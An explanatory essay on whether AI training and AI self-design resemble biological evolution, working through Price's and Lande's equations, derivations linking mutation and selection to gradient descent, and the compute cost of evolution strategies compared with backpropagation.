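# Evolution as a model of AI self-design: gradient-based and genetic search compared

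## What is being compared when AI design is likened to evolution?

People who build or study artificial intelligence have long used biological evolution as a model for their work. Evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, because organisms were copied with small errors and some left more offspring than others. The comparison has become more relevant now that AI systems help design their successors. The predictions people draw from it depend on which part of AI development they liken to evolution, and writers on the subject have made three quite different choices.

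The comparison dates from the first years of computing. Turing (1950) introduced the imitation game as a test of machine thinking and estimated how long it would take to write a program that could play it. At his own pace of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty workers would need fifty years, provided they discarded nothing. To save time, he proposed writing a program for a child's mind, which might need rather little mechanism, and then educating it. An experimenter would not find a good "child machine" at the first attempt, so they would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing matched the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

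Turing expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent observer can measure it sooner. The experimenter is also "not restricted to random mutations". Someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. Turing still wanted some randomness in the learning itself. Where a problem has many solutions, he thought random trial better than a systematic search, which might start in a long stretch containing none.

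According to Langdon's *Genetic Programming entries for Alan M Turing*, Turing had already described a "genetical or evolutionary search" in a 1948 text, in which combinations of genes are sought with survival value as the criterion. The working method came from John Holland, who encountered the mathematics of natural selection as a graduate student at Michigan in the mid-1950s. According to the website A History of AI, Holland saw that one could specify a test for a good answer and leave the search to the computer. His genetic algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions and breed new ones from the best. The expectation of runaway speed has a separate origin in the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, which he called an "intelligence explosion". Good's argument requires a capable designer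 but does not depend on a population or selection.

### One generation and one training step

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. As long as all three hold, the population changes.

Suppose that twenty of a hundred finches have long beaks, the rest have short ones, and the long-beaked birds leave 10 per cent more offspring. If chicks reliably inherit their parents' beaks, the long-beaked share rises from 20 to about 21.6 per cent in one generation. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) applies the standard formula used here to the same kind of case. If inheritance is unreliable, the share fluctuates and no improvement accumulates. Mutation adds a few birds with new beak shapes, most of them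 useless. The process involves no reasoning about why a long beak helps or what beak would be better still.

Lewontin's conditions do not require genes, or even scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat meet the conditions if one divides faster. Lewontin also described test-tube experiments on strands of RNA that an enzyme copies. With a chemical inhibitor present, the original strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, after 8.2 minutes the original has quadrupled and the mutant has multiplied about seventeenfold.

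A neural network consists of many simple units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) describes the usual aim of training as approximating a function, so that the network produces a particular output for a given input. The usual method is gradient descent, and a toy network with two weights in a chain is enough to show one step of it.

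Let the input be 2, the first weight 1 and the second weight 3, so that the output is 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. The right answer is 10. The step begins with a score, here the squared error: (6 − 10)² = 16. Backpropagation then works backwards from the output, using the chain rule of calculus, to find how fast the error changes with each weight. The slope is −48 for the first weight and −16 for the second, so raising either would reduce the error, and raising the first would do so three times as fast. The update multiplies each slope by a small step size, say 0.01, and subtracts the result from the weight:

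new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The weights become 1.48 and 3.16, the output 9.35 and the error 0.42. A large model repeats this for billions of weights at once.

Nothing in the finches' evolution corresponded to the backward calculation, and the network did not compete with other networks or reproduce. But networks can also be trained without gradients. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) describes genetic algorithms that score a population of networks and make the next generation by adding random noise to the weights of the best performers. It cites work in which such algorithms learned complex tasks about as well as gradient descent did.

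### Three candidates for the role of evolution

Someone who says that AI "evolves" may be referring to the training of weights, the search over designs, or the copying and competition of finished systems. The biological terms mean something different in each case.

| | Training of weights | Design search | Copying and competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype | The weights | Architecture, learning rule, training code or agent program | The weights and code of a finished system |
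| Phenotype | The network's behaviour | The behaviour of the system built from the design | The system's behaviour in use |
| Fitness | A low error on the training task | A high score once the system is built and tested | The number of copies or successors the system leaves |
| Generation | One update of the weights | One round of proposing, building and testing | One round of copying or replacement |

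Turing's child machine belongs in the middle column. His experimenter varies the machine's structure, and each candidate then receives an education, which is the closest thing in his scheme to training.

*Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) formalizes the comparison in the training column. It identifies the genotype with a network's weights and biases and the phenotype with the states of its neurons, and treats a standard equation of selection as a kind of gradient ascent. Buckman gives an informal version, which is more widely useful, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. He starts from some familiar complaints about AI training. A language model reads several orders of magnitude more text than any person, it needs a large dataset to acquire a skill that a human picks up from an explanation, and training it on one skill can wreck another. Buckman argues that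 gradient descent should be compared with human evolution rather than with learning in a lifetime, because both are slow and resource-intensive and compress vast experience into a fixed inheritance. He compares human learning instead with in-context learning, in which a model adapts to the instructions and examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

Some numerical evidence supports separating the two phases in this way. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated that a version of the language model Llama 3 with 70 billion weights stored about 0.07 bits for each token (a word or piece of a word) it read in training. While the model is answering, its working memory grows by about 320 kilobytes for each token in the prompt, roughly 35 million times as much. This suggests two very different kinds of storage, but it does not show that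 the slower one resembles evolution in particular, since a single person's long-term memory might also be slow and lossy.

Buckman concedes that language models already have more parameters than human DNA has room for. Patel puts the genome at three gigabytes, while seventy billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes. This difference matters because the two processes produce different things. Training specifies every connection in the finished network, whereas a genome cannot list all the connections in a brain. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calls this constraint a "genomic bottleneck" because the wiring has to pass through a compressed description and grow again in each animal.

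That observation leads many people to place evolution in the design column. On this view, evolution set the brain's architecture, starting state and learning rules, and people learn what they know as adults from experience. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes spells out the comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, using a program that plays Pac-Man. The human genome corresponds to the repository of code for training and running the player, a human lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained player. Evolution corresponds to the work of the engineers who wrote the code, which Byrnes describes as intelligent design.

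Byrnes also had a reason to expect engineers to keep that role. He argued that automated search suits things that take little compute to run and are very complicated, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. He saw learning algorithms as the opposite, because a single trial may occupy a supercomputer for weeks and the principles behind them are fairly simple. He made this argument in the GPT-3 era, before language models were proposing code changes in such searches, and his claim about learning algorithms has held up better than his claim about what search suits. Trials of new learning methods still take a lot of compute, but language models can choose changes based on what the code does, so they need fewer trials than blind mutation would.

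Buckman and Byrnes disagree partly about brains and partly about language models. If the genome supplies mainly a learning algorithm, Byrnes's table fits well. Zador, however, thinks most animal behaviour is innate, encoded in highly structured wiring that lets a newborn learn very fast. On that view, evolution is somewhat closer to the training of weights. A follow-up, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, avoids the choice by modelling evolution as an outer loop and learning as an inner one, with the small genome between them. On language models, Byrnes doubted that a model with frozen weights could build new understanding as it went along, and compared such a system to an amnesiac. Buckman treats in-context learning as the ability Byrnes found missing. The more a model can learn from its prompt, the better Buckman's mapping looks, because training has then produced a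 learner as well as a store of knowledge.

Another objection to the training mapping, from biology, is that selection requires a population and a single network is not one. Arthur replies with the example of a combination lock with 23 lettered wheels. Guessing whole combinations at one per second would take about 10²⁵ years to hit a chosen phrase. Spinning the wheels at random but fixing each one when it lands on the right letter takes about ten minutes, with one lock and no offspring. Arthur calls this cumulative selection and counts both Darwinian evolution and neural networks as special cases. This seems right as far as it goes, but it keeps the word "selection" by dropping reproduction, and so leaves out everything in biology that depends on organisms competing to leave descendants.

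The last column of the table involves reproduction again, because the systems there are finished products that people copy, modify, fund and abandon. Fitness has nearly its biological meaning here. Lewontin's remark that no particular mechanism of inheritance is necessary applies, since successors need only resemble their predecessors in whatever made the predecessors spread. In *Evolvable AI*, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish two such situations. In a "breeder" scenario, humans set the criteria and control reproduction, as they do with dogs. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection comes from the open environment in which the systems operate. According to a release on the paper from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, such systems could also pass on traits acquired during use and improve by design, whereas organisms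 must wait for useful mutations. This is Turing's second advantage, with the machine rather than the experimenter designing the improvements.

Self-design, in which AI systems propose changes to AI systems, therefore fits in two columns. It is design search as long as someone tests the proposals and keeps the best, and it becomes competition between lineages once a system's success determines how many successors it gets to design. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models this overlap by having humans set the fitness function and decide, at least at first, which systems receive computing power, while the programs determine what their descendants are like. The humans are like a breeder who chooses among litters but doesn't choose the matings. The model's predictions depend on its assumption about who controls the computing power.

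### An argument that changes mappings halfway

The following argument sounds reasonable. Natural selection and gradient descent are both very simple processes. Natural selection produced human intelligence, so gradient descent should be able to produce human-level intelligence too, given enough data and computing power.

*Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), a question on the forum LessWrong, identifies the fault in the argument. In the premise about humans, the simple process is natural selection, which searched over architectures, starting states and learning rules, so it belongs in the design column. In the premise about machines, the simple process is gradient descent, a learning rule that adjusts weights inside an architecture engineers have already chosen. Its proper counterpart is therefore whatever rule brains use to change their connections. That rule could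 be very complicated even if the process that produced it was simple, so the simplicity of natural selection is no evidence that a simple learning rule will be enough.

Using one mapping throughout could repair the argument, but each has a problem. Under the training mapping, selection and gradient descent both adjust an inherited description, but the bottleneck is a difficulty because what humans inherited was mostly not a finished network. Under the design mapping, natural selection corresponds to the whole history of people inventing and discarding architectures, which is neither simple nor blind. The conclusion may still be true. Byrnes, who rejects the evolutionary analogy, took GPT-3 as strong evidence that a learning algorithm people wrote and understood could acquire a common-sense model of the world. His evidence was the behaviour of a trained network, which does not depend on comparing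 training with evolution.

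## Is natural selection a form of gradient ascent?

Natural selection is a form of gradient ascent in a limited sense. Gradient ascent is gradient descent with the sign reversed, so it increases a score instead of reducing an error. Since the 1970s, biologists have had an equation in which a population's average traits move up the slope of fitness, and it closely resembles the update rule for the two-weight network above. When changes are small and fitness varies smoothly, selection moves the average in a direction that depends on both the fitness gradient and the population's own variation. The equation doesn't specify how a process obtains the gradient or how long each step takes.

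### From the Price equation to Lande's equation

The derivation starts from an identity that George Price published in 1970. Take any trait that can be given a number, and compare its average in a population with its average one generation later. Price split the change into two parts. A selection term covers the effect of some individuals leaving more offspring than others, and an inheritance term covers offspring that differ from their parents:

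Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is an individual's trait, z̄ is the population's average trait, w is the individual's relative fitness (its number of offspring divided by the population's average), and Δz is the difference in the trait between its offspring and itself. Cov is covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and E is an average over the parents.

In the finch example from the previous section, if a long beak counts as 1 and a short beak as 0, the average is the share of long-beaked birds. Relative fitness is about 1.078 for the long-beaked birds and 0.980 for the rest, so the selection term is 0.0157, which raises the share from 20 to about 21.6 per cent, as before. The inheritance term is zero if chicks always inherit their parents' beaks. If 5 per cent of the long-beaked birds' chicks grow short beaks instead, the inheritance term is −0.0108 and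 most of the gain disappears. If a little over 7 per cent do, the two terms cancel and the share stays at 20 per cent.

Price's equation makes no assumptions about genes or about why some individuals do better. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) stresses that the equation is only a rearranged definition of the change in an average. It therefore cannot be false, but it cannot predict anything without the fitnesses.

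Two assumptions turn it into an equation about gradients, and *Geometric framework for biological evolution* gives a short derivation. If offspring resemble their parents on average, the inheritance term drops out. If fitness is also close to a straight-line function of the traits over the range the population covers, the covariance of fitness with a trait is just the slope multiplied by the trait's variance. With several traits, the covariances between them matter too, and the result is the equation that Russell Lande introduced in the 1970s:

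Δz = G ∇ln W

In this equation, z is the vector of mean traits and W is mean fitness. The selection gradient, ∇ln W, gives the rate at which the logarithm of mean fitness rises with each trait. The G matrix, G, has the heritable variance of each trait on its diagonal and the covariances between traits off it. G excludes variation that parents do not pass on, because that variation does not affect the next generation.

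Suppose that beak length and beak depth each have a heritable variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.9, because most of the genes that lengthen a beak also deepen it:

G = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

If selection favours longer and deeper beaks equally, with a gradient of (0.1, 0.1), each trait changes by 1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If it favours longer but shallower beaks just as strongly, with a gradient of (0.1, −0.1), length increases by only 0.01 and depth decreases by the same amount. The population moves nineteen times as far in the first case because it contains many birds with large or small beaks and very few with long, shallow ones.

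A plain gradient step with a step size of 1 would move the traits the same distance in both cases, by (0.1, 0.1) in one and (0.1, −0.1) in the other, and would raise log fitness by about 0.02 each time. Selection raises it by 0.038 when the traits can change together and by 0.002 when they have to change in opposite directions. The two procedures can also move the traits in different directions. If only length affects fitness, the gradient is (0.1, 0) and a plain step leaves depth unchanged. Selection moves the population by (0.1, 0.09), so beaks become deeper even though depth brings no benefit.

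### G as a preconditioner

In optimisation, a preconditioner is a matrix that multiplies the gradient before each step. Engineers use one because error surfaces often resemble long, narrow valleys, steep across and gently sloped along their length. Plain gradient steps short enough not to overshoot the far side make very slow progress towards the lower end. Newton's method deals with this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the surface's curvature, which gives long steps in directions where the surface is nearly straight and short ones where it bends sharply.

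G has the same effect on a population's step. An engineer chooses a preconditioner to suit the surface, but a population has whatever heritable variation its history has left it. The G matrix in the example would help a population evolve larger beaks and hinder it from evolving long, shallow ones.

Selection also changes G. Frank notes that under strong selection the better variants spread and variation in that direction shrinks, which slows further change in that direction until mutation restores the variation. He contrasts this with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that draws candidates from a bell-shaped cloud around its current best guess. CMA-ES widens the cloud where the surface is straight and narrows it where the surface bends, while keeping enough spread to continue searching. Biological mutation does not adjust this way in these models because it does not depend on where past improvements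 came from.

### Frank's force-metric-bias law

Frank starts from the Price equation and arrives at a general form for an update of any set of parameters θ, whether they are the average traits of a population or the weights of a single network:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is usually the slope of performance with respect to the parameters. The metric M is a matrix that rescales the force, as G does. The bias b covers systematic changes that the current slope does not cause, and the noise ξ covers random changes that average to zero. He places selection and the standard optimisers in this scheme as follows.

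| Process | Force f | Metric M | Bias b | Noise ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Slope at the current weights | One step size for every direction | None | None with all the data; sampling error with random batches |
| Newton's method | Slope at the current weights | Inverse of the curvature | None | None |
| Adam | Slope at the current weights | A step size for each weight, smaller where recent gradients were large or noisy | Momentum from past gradients | Sampling error from random batches |
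| Natural selection | Slope of fitness across the population's individuals | Covariance matrix of the traits | Fitness-weighted change from parents to offspring | Chance |

Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers for neural networks, has an entry in every column. It keeps a running average of past gradients, which supplies the momentum, and a running average of their squares, which sets the step size for each weight. Frank describes this as using history in place of a population. A population samples many points at once, while Adam visits points one after another and keeps a summary of their gradients.

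An equation about populations can describe a single network because the update depends only on M, f, b and ξ. Two populations with very different members make the same average move if these four quantities are the same. As a population shrinks towards a single point, the slope of fitness across its members also approaches the ordinary gradient at that point. There is then no population from which to calculate M, so the algorithm's designer has to supply it another way.

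This also leaves room for disagreement about which optimiser evolution resembles. In *Geometric framework*, the answer depends on how G relates to the random fluctuations in the fitness gradient. If G is unrelated to them, selection corresponds to stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from random batches of data. If G is small where the fluctuations are large, selection looks more like Adam or natural gradient descent, another preconditioned method. Biologists have measured G in many populations, but nobody has directly measured the covariance of the fluctuations.

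Frank presents his law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, and calls it a "notational partition" of change. In *Direct From Darwin* (2026), the philosopher Daniel Grimmer objects that this makes the law weaker than it looks, because it is "taxonomic rather than generative". One can sort an optimiser's parts into the law's four categories, but a biologist cannot learn from this what kind of reproduction or fitness function would produce that optimiser, or whether any would. Grimmer also points out that the noise term is not derived from genetic drift, the random change that comes from sampling a finite number of individuals.

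I think the objection is right, and that it applies to much informal talk of evolution and training as "the same algorithm".

 To answer it, someone has to begin with mutation and selection and derive a gradient step from them.

### Deriving a gradient step from mutation and selection

The simplest derivation, in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020), uses a single network rather than a population. Each trial adds a small random number to every weight and measures the network's error again. The network keeps any change that does not raise the error. If the error rises, the network keeps the change with a probability that falls as the rise gets larger, and otherwise returns to its previous weights.

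A network with one weight shows why this follows the gradient. Suppose that each mutation moves the weight up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, and that the error rises by 2 per unit of weight. At a standard setting, the acceptance rule keeps every downward move and 82 per cent of upward moves, so the weight falls by an average of about 0.009 per trial. On a slope twice as steep, it keeps 67 per cent of upward moves, and the average fall is about 0.016. The average movement is therefore nearly proportional to the slope, as in gradient descent, and becomes exactly proportional as the size of the mutations approaches zero.

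Whitelam and colleagues prove this for networks of any architecture. The average path over many runs is that of gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation and β measures how strictly the rule rejects harmful changes. If the rule rejects all of them, the average step still points down the gradient, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is. The match also held in simulations with mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks. The match does not extend to methods in which networks exchange information or change their structure.

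Grimmer accepts the mathematics but thinks it has little to do with biology, because the acceptance rule comes from statistical physics. Engineers usually lower the learning rate during training. An evolutionary equivalent would require β or the mutation rate to change on a schedule, and no biological process obviously causes that.

*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) starts instead from a population-genetics model in which each individual has one copy of its genome, selection is strong and mutations are rare. Each mutation therefore spreads or disappears, depending on its own effect on fitness, before the next arrives. The matching algorithm tries many random changes up to a fixed size and keeps the best. On a smooth surface, the best very small change of a given size points along the gradient, and with enough trials, one of them will come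 arbitrarily close to that direction.

The proof requires the number of trials to grow without limit and the step size to shrink towards zero. Kucharavy and colleagues think an infinite population is unnecessary in practice, though a random direction in a space of many weights is rarely close to the gradient. They also exclude any algorithm that combines the scores of several candidates, including genetic algorithms with crossover and most evolution strategies. The biological model describes organisms that were already well adapted before their environment changed, so its closest counterpart in AI is the late stage of training, or adapting a trained network to a new task.

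### Grimmer's lineages

Both derivations produce a step with no preconditioner. Grimmer obtains a much wider family of optimisers by tracking a population whose genotypes vary. The organisms are asexual, and each genotype is a list of continuous numbers. In every generation, fitter genotypes leave more offspring and blind mutation adds variation.

If a group's genotypes form a bell-shaped distribution, narrow enough that fitness curves little across it, the distribution is still approximately bell-shaped after one generation. Its mean has moved by its variance multiplied by the gradient of log fitness, which is Lande's equation again, and mutation has made it wider. The variance therefore acts as the learning rate. For example, log fitness might have a constant slope of 2 along one trait, with mutations adding 0.01 to the variance each generation. A single founder has no variation, so the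 mean does not move in the first generation. It then moves by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 over the next three generations as variation accumulates.

Eventually the cloud becomes too wide for the approximation. Grimmer then follows a smaller group within it, chosen at random. A wide cloud can be divided into narrower ones, and the narrower they are, the more widely their centres are scattered. Picking one at random therefore shifts the centre by a random amount, and this shift is the model's genetic drift. Its variance has to satisfy a noise condition:

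noise variance = mutation variance − (next learning rate − current learning rate)

Suppose the learning rate is 0.50 and the mutation variance is 0.01. Keeping the learning rate constant requires noise with a variance of 0.01, and cutting it to 0.45 requires a noise variance of 0.06. The learning rate cannot rise above 0.51 in one generation, because the noise variance would have to be negative. With several traits, each quantity becomes a matrix, and the same condition fixes the noise in every direction. The size and shape of the next group also cannot depend on the gradient at its centre, because the variance is divided before the centre is chosen at random.

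An optimiser that meets these conditions traces a possible line of descent in the model. Stochastic gradient descent with the right added noise meets them, as do versions of Newton's method and natural gradient descent with small changes to their timing. Each preconditioner corresponds to a different way of dividing the population into groups. Following all the groups and weighting each by its accumulated fitness gives the same total population for any division.

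Adam needs a larger change, because its momentum can carry the weights forward where the current gradient is zero. A population in this model cannot do that, because no genotype has an advantage there and only drift can move a lineage. Grimmer replaces the momentum with extra variance in the direction of past gradients. Past progress then amplifies any current selection in that direction, but adds nothing where there is no selection.

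He tested the altered version on the Rosenbrock function, a standard two-dimensional problem with a narrow, curving ridge. Adam and the altered Adam both climbed the ridge. Gradient ascent without a preconditioner needed such small steps that mutation overwhelmed selection, and it wandered at random. The test indicates that Adam still works after the alteration, but a two-parameter problem is weak evidence about networks with billions of parameters.

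Because the population can be divided in any way, there is also a limit to what we can learn about evolution from the derivation. In Grimmer's extreme case, each lineage follows one individual at a time. Such a lineage has no variance, so it drifts without ever responding to a gradient. Selection then appears only in the weighting, as the few lineages that happened to drift uphill make up most of the later population. This describes the same evolution as accurately as an account in which the lineages behave like Newton's method. An optimiser's path can therefore be a real line of descent without being a typical one, and Grimmer says there is no general reason for a population's variance to evolve towards the preconditioner an engineer would prefer.

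### Where the assumptions fail

The results differ in how much they assume, and the most general of them is also the least informative.

| Result | Size of changes | Inheritance | Fitness or score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price equation | Any | Any | Any |
| Lande equation | Fitness nearly linear across the population | Offspring resemble parents on average; sex allowed | Depends on the traits |
| Whitelam and colleagues | Very small mutations | None: one network | A set error function |
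| Kucharavy and colleagues | Very small steps, unlimited trials | One copy of the genome, no mixing | Smooth, and the same for all trials in a step |
| Grimmer | Population narrow compared with the bends in fitness | Asexual | Independent of the rest of the population |

Every row except the top one depends on changes being small, because gradient descent uses only the slope at a point, and a large mutation can land beyond a dip or a bend. This is a difficulty for genomes because DNA has four letters and nothing in between. Lande's equation avoids the problem by describing traits such as beak length, which vary almost continuously when many genes each contribute a little. *Geometric framework* assigns coordinates to the letters and assumes a smooth map from them to traits, but acknowledges that the map can be drawn in more than one way.

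The mathematical case for treating natural selection as gradient ascent assumes that traits vary continuously. Network weights fit this assumption well, but design search often does not. There is no halfway version between two learning rules, and a one-line change to a program can stop it from running. Some design choices, such as the learning rate, are continuous, but for most changes to code there is no gradient for selection to follow. The case is therefore weakest for AI self-design.

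Grimmer's result requires asexual inheritance because lineages that interbreed cannot be followed separately and then added up. Lande's equation allows sexual reproduction, but in a sexual population G includes only the variation that genes contribute independently of one another, because mating breaks up combinations of genes that work well together.

For natural selection to act as gradient ascent, fitness can change over time but must not depend on the makeup of the population. In Grimmer's model, each generation can face a different environment, much as each training step can use a different batch of data. But suppose that a parasite attacks whichever type of host is most common. Each type loses its advantage as it spreads, and the population can keep changing without average fitness ever rising. The Price equation still accounts for every change, but the fitness gradient shifts as the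 population changes. Something similar happens in self-play, where a system learns against copies of itself, and finished AI systems that compete for users would often be in the same position.

A population can also evolve without its average changing. If half the birds evolve longer beaks and half evolve shorter ones, the mean length may stay the same even though no bird has a beak of that length any more. A single network cannot split in this way. Populations can also search regions where a single point would have no gradient to follow. Grimmer imagines a maze in which every corridor is equally fit and the walls are fatal. Mutation spreads the population along the corridors until some of it reaches the exit.

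Even when all the assumptions hold, the match is only with the average path. In the scheme of Whitelam and colleagues, the noise is equally strong in every direction, whereas the noise in stochastic gradient descent depends on the data. Kucharavy and colleagues cite evidence that the noise helps networks generalise and that its exact distribution matters little. If so, this difference may not affect many predictions, but it is a reason to use the word "equivalent" carefully.

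### A shared equation at different speeds

These results don't imply that evolution and training improve things at similar rates, since two processes can follow the same formula at different speeds. Lande's equation gives the change per generation, and a generation may last twenty minutes in bacteria or decades in people. The rate depends just as much on the size of G. If a long bout of selection halves the variation in the beak example, the response to the same gradient falls from 0.19 to 0.095. Gradient descent has no such built-in loss, because the engineer sets the step size.

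Another reason for caution is that, in the proofs, selection matches gradient ascent most exactly when mutations are small, which is also when the search is slowest. In the one-weight example, mutations of 0.1 moved the weight by about 0.009 per trial on average. Mutations of 0.01 would follow the gradient more closely but move the weight only about 0.0001 per trial. Each random mutation would also be about a hundred times as large as the average movement, compared with eleven times for mutations of 0.1, so the trend would take many more trials to show.

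Training also computes the gradient by backpropagation, which has no counterpart in a population. The gradient affects a population only through differences in how many offspring its members leave. Training and selection can both multiply the gradient by a matrix and take the same step, but the equation for that step does not include the work needed to find the gradient.

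## How much faster is a gradient than mutation and selection?

A gradient is much faster than mutation and selection wherever engineers can calculate it exactly, because mutation and selection have to find by trial what backpropagation calculates directly. The advantage grows with the size of the network. For a network with a billion weights, a simple calculation gives an advantage of more than 300 million to one, but a calculation better suited to networks that have already learned a great deal gives a few hundred to one. Experiments have found little difference in some kinds of fine-tuning, where a trained model practises a narrower task, because there the gradient method also has to learn from random samples.

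### The cost of estimating a gradient by trial

An evolution strategy makes copies of a network, adds small random numbers to the weights of each copy, and scores the copies. It then moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly. Because it uses the bad scores as well as the good ones, it wastes less information than a search that keeps only the best mutant, so it gives a generous estimate of what mutation and selection can do.

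Suppose we make each perturbation by drawing a number for every weight from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, then scaling them all down until the error surface is nearly straight over that distance. The change in the score gives the slope along that perturbation. Multiplying the perturbation by its slope gives a crude estimate of the gradient, and averaging n of these gives a better one. The average approaches the gradient as n grows, but slowly, because every perturbation also includes movement perpendicular to the gradient, which takes many samples to cancel.

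If the network has d weights, the random part of a single estimate has, on average, d + 1 times the squared length of the true gradient. Averaging n estimates divides that by n. The signal share is the squared length of the true gradient divided by the average squared length of the estimate:

signal share = 1 / (1 + (d + 1)/n) = n / (n + d + 1)

For the two-weight network in the first section, 30 perturbations would give a signal share of 30/33, or 91 per cent. For a billion weights, they would give about one part in 33 million. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) proves nearly the same result for perturbations that move every weight up or down by the same amount, with d − 1 in place of d + 1.

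To turn this into a speed, assume that the error surface curves equally in every direction, so that a sideways step does as much harm as an overshoot of the same length. If g is the gradient, η the step size and L the curvature, then on average

fall in error = η|g|² − ½Lη²|g|² / (signal share)

The first term is the decrease in error from moving downhill, and the second is the increase in error from curvature, which noise makes larger. With the best step size, the fall in error equals the signal share times the fall from an exact gradient step. An update from 30 perturbations therefore reduces error by one 33-millionth as much as an exact gradient step.

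Computing a gradient also takes more arithmetic than scoring a mutated copy. Scoring a copy takes one forward pass, in which the network turns an input into an output. Backpropagation needs a forward pass and then a backward pass that takes about twice as much arithmetic, for a total equal to about three forward passes.

| Method | Forward passes per update | Progress per update | Backpropagation's advantage for the same computation |
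|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 3 | 1 | – |
| 30 perturbations, a billion equally curved directions | 30 | 0.00000003 | 333 million |
| 30 perturbations, 1,000 curved directions | 30 | 0.029 | 344 |

A larger population would not change the second row much, because progress and computation increase in the same proportion until n approaches d. Each forward pass therefore makes about a billionth of the progress of an exact step. A larger network increases backpropagation's advantage, as Chaubard and colleagues point out. Doubling the number of weights doubles both the number of perturbations needed for the same accuracy and the computation in each forward pass, so the computation per update quadruples, while for backpropagation it only doubles.

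Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, describe the same problem in terms of distance. With 7 billion weights and 30 perturbations, an update moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit along the gradient. *Hyper-ES* (2026) treats this as a reason not to search all of a language model's weights directly, since the irrelevant movement accumulates even when the model is hardly improving. Yet direct searches have worked with populations of about 30.

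### If only a thousand directions matter

Most of the 333 million comes from the assumption of equal curvature. Random movement does no harm in a direction where the error surface is flat. If a network has a billion weights but its error surface curves in only 1,000 directions, equally in each, and the gradient lies within those directions, then noise in the other 999,999,000 is harmless and 1,000 replaces d in the formula. The signal share of 30 perturbations rises to 30/1,031, or 2.9 per cent, which gives the last row of the table. As long as the population is much smaller than the number of curved directions, backpropagation's advantage is about a third of that number.

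The figure of 1,000 is an illustration, but large pretrained networks seem closer to this case than to the first. Pretraining has already built most of the abilities that a new task requires, so fine-tuning may only need to change which of them the model uses. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning in a small number of dimensions could work about as well as adjusting all the weights. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a more extreme case, in which researchers taught a model mathematical reasoning by updating 13 parameters.

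Finding a good solution within a few dimensions does not prove that the others are flat, so evidence about curvature is more relevant. *Neural Thickets* also cites work by Liang and colleagues in which a few directions account for most of the improvement from fine-tuning. According to *CurvZO* (2026), curvature in language models is very uneven, with most of it in a tiny subset of the parameters.

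The population sizes that work in practice also suggest that some weights matter more than others, since larger models would otherwise need larger populations. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested populations of 8 to 64 on school mathematics problems and found that the smallest model needed a larger population than the others. That model, with half a billion weights, got worse later in training at populations of 8 and 16 but kept improving at 32 and 64. For models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, populations of 16, 32 and 64 gave much more similar results.

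Population size is an imperfect measure of dimension, however, because it also depends on how finely the score distinguishes candidates. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a test that counts how often a perturbation and its mirror image get the same score. Tied pairs give the search no information. If 90 per cent of pairs tie, 29 pairs are needed for a 95 per cent chance that at least one has different scores.

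Sideways movement occurs even when it does little harm. Dailey and colleagues cite a measurement from *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) in which the weights of fine-tuned models drifted almost exactly as far as a random walk would take them. The models improved anyway, which would be very surprising if all the weights mattered equally.

### When there is no useful gradient

Backpropagation only works if every operation between the weights and the score has a useful slope. Most changes to program code have no slope (see the previous section). Rounding causes a similar problem, since a small change to a number usually leaves its rounded value the same.

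The score can also be an obstacle to gradient descent. Suppose a model passes a test if one weight is above 1 and fails otherwise, and the weight is now 0.9. The slope of the score there is zero, so gradient descent leaves the weight unchanged. If an evolution strategy makes copies of the model and perturbs the weight with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 16 per cent of them will pass. With the weight at 0.95, about 31 per cent would pass, so the average score of the copies does have a slope.

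Many language-model tasks have scores like this, because a checker marks the final answer right or wrong. The usual solution is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers at random and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Backpropagation calculates exactly how to change the probability of a given answer, but which answers to encourage depends on the sample. Neither method has access here to the noise-free gradient that produced the 333 million figure.

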